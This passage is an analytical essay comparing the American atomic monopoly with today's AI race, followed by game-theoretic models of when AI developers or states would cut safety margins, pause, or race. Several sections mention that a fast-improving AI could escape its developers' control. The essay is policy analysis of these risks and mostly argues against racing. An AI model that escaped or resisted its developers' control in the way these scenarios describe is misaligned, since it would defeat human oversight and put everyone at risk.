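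Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. Marc Trachtenberg puts more weight on the balance of nuclear forces. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), he argues that American leaders watched the balance closely and behaved more assertively once a military build-up had improved their position in the early 1950s. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Trachtenberg concentrates on the years after the Soviet test, when the United States had far more bombs.

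By the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for two more bombs, while the United States had about 235 bombs. By 1952, the official American count was 841. The monopoly was over, but the gap in numbers had grown, and for several years the Soviet Union had little ability to strike the United States. If there was a period in which the United States could have won an atomic war with tolerable losses, it may therefore have come after the monopoly ended.

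### Why the United States did not strike first

The United States could have preserved its monopoly by using it to destroy the Soviet atomic project. In 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country that wasn't a firm ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The military historian Gentile says that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because many Americans believed their country should never strike first.

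The simplest explanation for American restraint is that an attack might have failed. By Rosenberg's figures, the United States had 13 unassembled bombs and a few dozen aircraft to carry them in mid-1947. It also didn't know where all the important Soviet plants were, so it could have killed a great many people without being sure of stopping the Soviet atomic project. Even if the bombing had worked, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

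The shortage of bombs was also partly a choice. American factories built 264 bombs in 1950 and 644 in 1952, by the official count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* puts the peak stockpile at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Physics and engineering limited how fast production could grow in 1946, but a government determined to use its monopoly before it ended would have tried much harder to increase production.

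George Quester treats American restraint as a puzzle in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). He asks why the United States did not use its atomic bombs to keep the Soviet Union from getting its own when it could have done so, and he considers morality, public opinion and expectations about how long the monopoly would last, as well as the military obstacles.

Expectations about how long the monopoly would last probably mattered a lot. A president who thought it would last until 1953 or 1965 had little reason to start a terrible war in 1947. The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test had shown how short the monopoly was. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke in favour of a war for peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Trachtenberg shows that such ideas had more support among officials than people later assumed.

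By then the military case for restraint was somewhat weaker, and restraint depended more on moral and political objections to an attack. NSC 68, the government's strategic review of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and partly because it might not make the Soviet Union surrender. It recommended a military build-up instead.

Truman had used the bomb twice and was willing to use it again if the Soviet Union started a war, and in September 1948 he endorsed a policy of being ready to use it. But he didn't regard it as an ordinary weapon, and he kept the bombs in civilian custody. During the Korean War, American officials repeatedly studied atomic attacks and found few good targets, strong opposition from allies and a risk of a wider war. President Eisenhower later complained that a taboo surrounded the bomb and said he wanted to end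 it.

Before about 1948, the shortage of bombs and the threat to Western Europe are enough to explain why the United States didn't attack. After that, Truman's reluctance and public opinion become more important. The evidence can't show what a more ruthless president would have done, but one would probably have ordered more bombs early on. American military weakness in 1949 was therefore probably due in part to American restraint.

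### How far the precedent applies to AI

The atomic monopoly is only one case, and Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians distrust the general lessons policymakers want from nuclear history. But others find the comparison with AI useful. Ferguson (June 2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likened the current American lead in AI to the period between August 1945 and August 1949, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

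The atomic monopoly supports the claim that leads are shorter than leaders expect. Ferguson wrote that the United States would have Anthropic's Mythos, and China would not, for at least six months, but China's Z.ai roughly matched Mythos on one hacking test in about four months. Ferguson also quotes Anthropic's aim of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, a quarter to a half as long as the atomic monopoly.

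Groves's mistake about uranium is relevant to controls on chips. He was right that the Soviet Union lacked good ore, but he underestimated what it could do with poor ore, a great deal of labour and a government willing to commit almost any resources. China might similarly make up for worse chips by using more of them. The comparison is limited because a country can mine low-grade uranium at home more easily than it can copy the machines that make advanced chips.

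The bomb's history is also good evidence that a country can have a powerful technology without using it to dominate. But this may be less reassuring for AI, because American leaders thought they had plenty of time, and a government that knows its lead is only seven months might feel it has to act at once.

A leader in transformative AI might also have options that seem less terrible than bombing cities. There is no taboo against outgrowing a rival's economy, and the leader might persuade itself that disabling enemy weapons with a cyberattack was humane. Ferguson thinks the current American government shows much less self-restraint than Truman's did. But an American president who tried to disarm China or Russia would risk immediate nuclear retaliation, which Truman did not face because his rival had no nuclear weapons.

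Ferguson fears that China might act first, perhaps by asserting the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gaining control over its chip industry. Stalin responded to the American atomic monopoly by building a bomb and strengthening his air defences, so the precedent doesn't directly support this fear. But Stalin had no easy way to attack the American project, while China is very close to the factories that make most of America's advanced chips.

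Ferguson hopes for an arms-control agreement instead. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to limit its weapons until it had caught up, but argues that China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt this. A country that is behind may think a deal would make its inferiority permanent, particularly if the leader keeps its advantage until the last stage. An AI agreement would have a better chance if both sides had to accept limits at the same time.

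The length of the atomic monopoly is a poor guide to how much a leading AI developer could achieve before rivals caught up. Unlike the bomb, AI already helps researchers develop better versions of it. If that research accelerated enough, seven months could produce a larger gap in ability than four years did in the 1940s.

AI is also easier to copy than an atomic bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed four years of mining and construction to build one. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only chips to run it. The atomic case may therefore overstate how long a leader could keep its advantage after a serious theft.

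Finally, the American government owned every atomic bomb, whereas competing private companies own the leading AI models. Truman gave up no revenue by leaving his bombs in storage, while a company that withheld its best model would lose customers. But a company can't order a war by itself. Its government would first have to notice what the model could do, get control of it and decide to use it, and these steps would take up part of the lead.

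## How the size of the prize changes the case for cutting safety margins

A developer can often finish a new system sooner by cutting its safety margin, meaning the time, testing and restraint it devotes to safety beyond what it needs to ship the system. This gives the developer a better chance of coming first but makes its system more likely to cause a catastrophe. The trade looks best when first place is worth far more than second. If the runner-up can expect to catch up within months and keep its independence, a developer has less reason to take the risk.

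### A worked example

This model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer, either a company or a country, has a chance p of coming first. Cutting its safety margin raises that chance to p + a. If the developer comes first, the cut also raises the chance that its system causes a catastrophe from r to r + b. If its rival comes first, the chance of a catastrophe is c. First place is worth W to the developer, second place is worth F, and a catastrophe is worth 0 whoever causes it.

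A developer that keeps its margin can expect

p(1 − r)W + (1 − p)(1 − c)F

and one that cuts it can expect

(p + a)(1 − r − b)W + (1 − p − a)(1 − c)F

Cutting therefore pays only if

a[(1 − r − b)W − (1 − c)F] > pbW

The left side is the gain from sometimes coming first instead of second, and the right side is the loss from adding risk to races the developer would have won anyway.

Suppose the developer starts with an even chance of winning and can add 10 percentage points by cutting its safety margin (p = 0.5, a = 0.1). Cutting also raises the risk of catastrophe if it wins from 5 to 15 percent (r = 0.05, b = 0.1). The risk if the rival wins is 10 percent (c = 0.1), and first place is worth 100. If second place is worth nothing, cutting raises the developer's expected result from 47.5 to 51. If second place is worth 60, cutting lowers it from 74.5 to 72.6. The expected result is the same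 either way when second place is worth about 39. Whatever second place is worth, cutting raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 7.5 to 13 percent.

The break-even point moves a lot when the other assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Cutting pays if second place is worth less than |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Cutting adds 20 points to the chance of winning | 67 |
| Cutting adds only 5 points | −17 |
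| Cutting adds 5 points of risk | 72 |
| Cutting adds 20 points of risk | −28 |
| The developer already has an 80 percent chance of winning | 6 |
| The developer has only a 20 percent chance | 72 |
| The rival's system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe | 70 |

A negative number means that cutting safety margins makes sense only for someone who thinks second place is worse than a catastrophe. Some people do think life under a hostile superpower would be that bad. If second place is worth −100, the cut in the original example is worth 12.5 points instead of 3.5, and it would still make sense if it added 30 points of risk.

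The less likely a developer is to win, the more reason it has to cut its safety margin, because it puts less at risk by doing so. A reckless rival also strengthens the case for cutting, since a developer that loses to it may suffer from a catastrophe the rival causes.

### When the rival can cut too

So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed. Now suppose both developers choose whether to cut their safety margins. Each has a 5 percent risk if it keeps its margin and a 15 percent risk if it cuts. They have an equal chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one cuts, it has a 60 percent chance. The table gives one developer's expected result for three values of second place.

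| What they do | Second place worth 0 | Worth 45 | Worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their margins | 47.5 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| This developer cuts, the rival doesn't | 51.0 | 68.1 | 73.8 |
| Both cut | 42.5 | 61.6 | 68.0 |
| The rival cuts, this developer doesn't | 38.0 | 61.0 | 68.6 |

If second place is worth nothing, each developer does better by cutting its safety margin whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't hold unless somebody enforces it. If second place is worth 45, each developer wants to keep its margin as long as the other does, so inspections that reassure both sides might be enough. If it is worth 60, each should keep its margin even if the other cuts. The incentives change when second place is worth about 37 and again at about 53.

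In the last case, two developers that understood their position wouldn't race at all. They might still race if they wrongly believed that second place was worth nothing.

### What the published models add

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0, where its system is certain to cause a disaster, and 1, where it is certain not to. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The paper calls e "enmity", but it measures how much better first place is than second. An F of 60 in the worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.4.

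If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Say that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can just win by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is big enough. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its system has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance is 50 percent, and at 0.2 the risk disappears.

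Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They drew each team's skill at random from a range between 0 and µ, where a larger µ makes skill more important relative to risk-taking. For two teams and a µ of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
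| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 42% |

Halving the prize always reduces a team's incentive to cut safety margins. Not knowing its own strength or how close its rivals are also reduces that incentive, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut them.

The percentages themselves mean little, but the direction of the effects is more believable. The percentages are high because the model assumes that a team can trade safety for skill one for one, and that complete safety sets a team back by the whole difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams.

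Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisiveness in this sense, like *a* in the worked example, concerns how much cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning, not how valuable winning is, so a decisive race could still have a small prize.

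They found that public information about capabilities was, on balance, less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. A state that overestimates its rival also takes more risks, so it is important to measure leads well. Chinese models look closer to American ones on public tests than on private tests, and an American government that relied on the public tests might accept dangers that the real gap didn't justify.

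RAND published a model of two countries developing AGI, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country either develops at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risks. First place is worth A and second place B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost K for the danger this creates. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

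(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K

Suppose x is 0.3, A is 100 and K is 10. If second place is worth nothing, the left side is 20, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 60, the left side falls to 8, and both countries can be careful without either wanting to defect.

In RAND's model, a smaller prize doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is also always stable for both countries to accelerate. Once its rival accelerates, a careful country faces the full danger anyway and is less likely to win. In the worked example, a developer's caution still makes the world safer whenever that developer wins. The worked example is probably more accurate for accidents, which depend on whose system comes first. RAND's model is probably more accurate for dangers such as war, which one country's haste can create for both.

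Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. If q is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, and G is how much more a country earns per round when both are careful than when it accelerates alone, mutual caution is stable if

((1 − q)/q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − K] < G

If second place is worth nothing, the bracket equals 10. G must then be more than 1.1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and more than 10 if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. Cooperation also requires caution to earn more than speed in the meantime, which is doubtful in a market where a leading company can stop growing after a few disappointing models.

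### When a pause is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by the philosopher Edward Roussel with Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models when two self-interested states would both stop racing towards superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes no risk. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − v, where v is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

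If its rival is pausing, a state does better by pausing too as long as

C ≥ (v/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

where s is the safety of a racing state (0.85), σ measures uncertainty about the technology, P is the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike, and e is now the mathematical constant. For evenly matched states and a σ of 0.1, the model gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage, v | Cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause holds | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
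|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

If the winner takes everything, a state will keep to a pause only if it thinks catastrophe is worse than total defeat by at least 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. If the winner gets only half of that advantage, the threshold falls to 0.3 times that gap. A pause is therefore much easier to sustain when winning is worth less.

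A state with a big lead, one that would win 88 percent of the time when both states behave alike, has good reason to pause while its rival does. But with a winner-takes-all prize, the laggard will join the pause only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe above about 3.6. Below that, it does better by racing while the leader is careful. If the size of the prize, v, falls to 0.5, the laggard's threshold drops to about 1.3.

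The model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be. In it, two states that pause still develop superintelligence, and one of them wins, with no risk. "Pausing" here is closer to perfectly careful development than to a halt, and nobody knows how to develop superintelligence that carefully. Roussel and colleagues also believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Most of their evidence comes from expert statements, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, and this evidence doesn't show that a government would give up a lead.

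### Two effects of a short lead

A short lead makes first place less valuable, which weakens the reason to cut safety margins, but it also gives the leader less time to spend on safety before its rival arrives. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula includes both effects by setting the leader's safety at Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, which here represents the size of the prize. A shorter lead therefore makes the race safer only if the prize shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.5. If the lead alone halves, safety falls to 0.25, and if enmity also halves, safety returns to 0.5.

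The prize for being first probably shrinks in jumps as the lead gets shorter. If disarming a nuclear-armed rival takes at least two years, a developer whose lead falls from three years to seven months loses the chance of military dominance, and the prize falls sharply. A further fall from seven months to two changes the strategic prize very little, because neither lead is long enough to disarm the rival, but it removes five months that the developer could have spent on testing.

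A short American lead over China gives the American government good reason to doubt that coming first is worth risking a disaster. But short leads between American companies, which are often less than three months apart, probably make safety worse, because these companies compete for customers and revenue and can lose both through even a small delay.

Mistaken beliefs make this worse. A government that wrongly thinks a seven-month lead is decisive faces the full time pressure of a close race, even though the prize is small.

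Two models from the Centre for the Governance of AI look more closely at the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't pursue a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind takes the risk and cuts corners on safety. *The IAEA Solution* considers a deal in which the leader shares some knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, much as nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the prize is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small. Sharing knowledge can work better than paying the laggard, because it keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal.

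### Spending a lead on safety

Some people who want to race say they would do it for safety. They would hurry now to build a lead, then use the lead to work on safety once their AI was close to being dangerous. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this among the common arguments against slowing down. In that version, safety work may be most useful just before a developer builds the dangerous system, so the developer should get as close as it can and then stop.

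This argument has some merit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers can learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and that powerful systems can do some of the safety research. A month of safety work in 2028 might achieve more than a year of it today.

But hurrying also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, developing AI twice as fast halves that time. Suppose a developer skips six months of safety work to gain a three-month lead, then spends the whole lead on safety. This improves safety overall only if a month of late work is worth more than two months of early work. If its rival hurries just as much, the developer gains no extra lead to use for safety work.

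The leader also has to stop at the right moment. It must recognise that its next system would be dangerous, know roughly how far behind its rival is, and accept the loss of revenue. Much of today's safety research, such as tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals, is useful only if the developer can hold back when the results are bad. A developer that has spent years putting speed first may find holding back very hard.

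The plan also uses the same months twice. A leader that spends four months of a seven-month lead on safety has only three left for gaining dominance. It can have both only if

lead time > time spent on safety + conversion time

and today's lead over China is probably too short for military conversion alone. Somebody who promises to spend the lead on safety is mostly giving up the prize that was supposed to justify the race.

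The plan makes more sense for a developer that cares more about a careful developer coming first than about dominance. Even then, a country that is already ahead doesn't need to race to gain a lead it can use. The United States could use part of its existing lead, much as Lifland would have it do if negotiations with China failed.

### Fast enough to win, slow enough to control

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that mattered for long. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars. He says atomic bombs were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being behind means having slightly worse aircraft.

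He thinks there isn't much of a race to win if AI develops slowly. The exception is if AI improved itself so quickly that a six-month lead turned into thousands of years of progress overnight, which would make coming second a disaster. But winning wouldn't help either, because the winner would almost certainly lose control of the AI. Nobody would have time to correct one version before a vastly more powerful one replaced it.

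The dilemma is strong at both extremes but doesn't cover the cases between them. If AI's abilities doubled every month, a six-month lead would mean a 64-fold gap, which might be enough for a decisive advantage if robots could also build things quickly. The developer would have a month to test each doubling, which is very little time but much more than one night.

The worked example can show why cutting safety margins may benefit a developer only at intermediate takeoff speeds. Suppose that in a slow takeoff, second place is worth 80 and cutting the margin adds 5 points of risk. The developer then loses 0.7 points by cutting. In an overnight takeoff, second place is worth nothing, but cutting adds 30 points of risk and the developer loses 8.5. In a takeoff lasting several months, second place might be worth 20 and cutting might add 10 points of risk, so the developer gains 1.7. These numbers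 are invented, and the range of speeds at which cutting helps could be narrow or nonexistent. Alexander's argument still shows that racers can't assume the prize grows while the risk stays the same, because fast progress increases both.

Alexander also doubts that it matters much who wins. After a technological singularity, he thinks, there would be so much wealth that almost any ruler who wasn't a sadist could give everyone a wonderful life. If so, coming second would be nearly as good as coming first, even if the winner dominated the world. This is the least convincing part of the essay. A ruler nobody could remove might care more about obedience, religion or revenge than about sharing wealth, and nobody could correct the mistake later. Alexander concedes that his argument depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist.

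### Whether speed serves the racer

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. AI companies are clearly racing, but racing may not be in their interest. The paper compares this to several cities competing to drag large wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy would get the treasure inside. If the horses were full of enemy soldiers, the fastest city would be the first to lose.

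Grace had made a similar argument in Time in 2023. She wrote that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but in AI the winner might be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because somebody more reckless might do it first. She said that whether sprinting makes sense depends on several things, including how much safer a slower pace would be and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

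The two-player example supports her claim when second place is worth 60, because a purely selfish developer should then keep its safety margin whatever its rival does. She is wrong about that developer if second place is worth nothing, since cutting the margin is then its best selfish choice, even though both developers end up worse off. Her claim doesn't hold for every race, but it puts the burden on racers to show that coming second would be a disaster.

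The case for cutting safety margins also depends on whose interests are at stake. Grace points out that most people don't care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors care a great deal. Suppose that a company values second place at 20 and the public values it at 95, because the public gets much the same AI either way. In the original worked example, the company then gains 1.7 points from cutting the margin, and the public loses about 5.

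Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this kind of reasoning to countries. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. They then change the values in three steps:

1. They cut mutual racing to 1, because haste raises several risks at once, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only some of these, and the rest need laws, treaties and institutions that take time.
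2. They cut racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage may need a large lead, and rivals can steal models or sabotage projects before it gets that large.
3. They raise mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate can also share safety research and lower the risk of war.

Mutual restraint then becomes the best outcome for each side, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good arguments for changing the numbers. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order depends on how far each number moves. If they had left racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, each country would still have wanted to race, as long as mutual racing was better than holding back alone. Their case against racing therefore relies on doubts about the decisive advantage or on large gains from cooperation. Dung also co-wrote the paper on moratoria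 with Roussel, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

Even in their final table, a country whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they don't think any country is certain to. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so the belief that a rival will race could be self-fulfilling. In 2025, they thought the race hadn't really started, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and talent still moved between countries. American policy has become more competitive since then, so this part of their argument is weaker now.

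### The racer's best reply

Racers can accept nearly all of this and still argue that even a small chance of permanent domination by a rival can justify large risks. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment is a blunt version of this argument. Most of the published models can't be used to test it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman limit enmity to 1, so a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, and Roussel and colleagues assume that defeat is better than catastrophe.

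In the worked example, suppose that second place is worth 80 if the rival leaves others alone, but that a victorious rival might dominate everyone for good. The developer can then replace F with an average of the two possibilities. Cutting the margin pays if domination is likely enough:

| What domination is worth | Cutting pays if the chance of domination is above |
|---|---|
| 0, as bad as a catastrophe | 51% |
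| −100 | 23% |
| −1,000 | 4% |

A small chance that a victorious rival would dominate everyone justifies cutting safety margins only if domination is many times worse than a catastrophe, because the cut does little to prevent domination. If that chance is 10 percent, cutting lowers the overall chance of domination from 4.5 to 3.6 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 7.5 to 13 percent. The developer adds about six percentage points of catastrophe risk for each point of domination risk it removes.

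Whether domination could be that much worse depends on the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is an accident that kills a million people, permanent tyranny over everyone could easily be many times worse, because the world could recover from the accident. If it is human extinction, the racer has to believe that life under the rival would be far worse than nobody living at all. Few people would say this about China, though some might say it about a permanent and sufficiently cruel regime.

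The case for cutting safety margins is much stronger when the extra risk is small. If cutting the margin raises the risk by only 1 percentage point and still raises the chance of winning by 10, it is worthwhile unless second place is worth more than about 99. A safety measure that delays a developer for months and barely reduces the risk isn't worth keeping in a close race.

The case for cutting safety margins is also stronger when the alternative is leaving the race altogether. A country that stopped while its rival continued would give up any chance of winning. On the worked example's numbers, racing with a cut margin and an even chance of winning would be better than stopping unless second place was worth more than about 94. Stopping would also raise the chance of domination, because it could give the rival a lead of several years, long enough to become dominant.

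A country that only keeps its safety margin takes a much smaller risk. If a seven-month lead is too short for the United States to dominate China, it is probably too short for China to dominate the United States. Advocates of racing who think a lead of months would be decisive for a rival need to explain why the rival could turn that lead into dominance so much faster than their own country could, or why a few more months of testing would set their country back by years.
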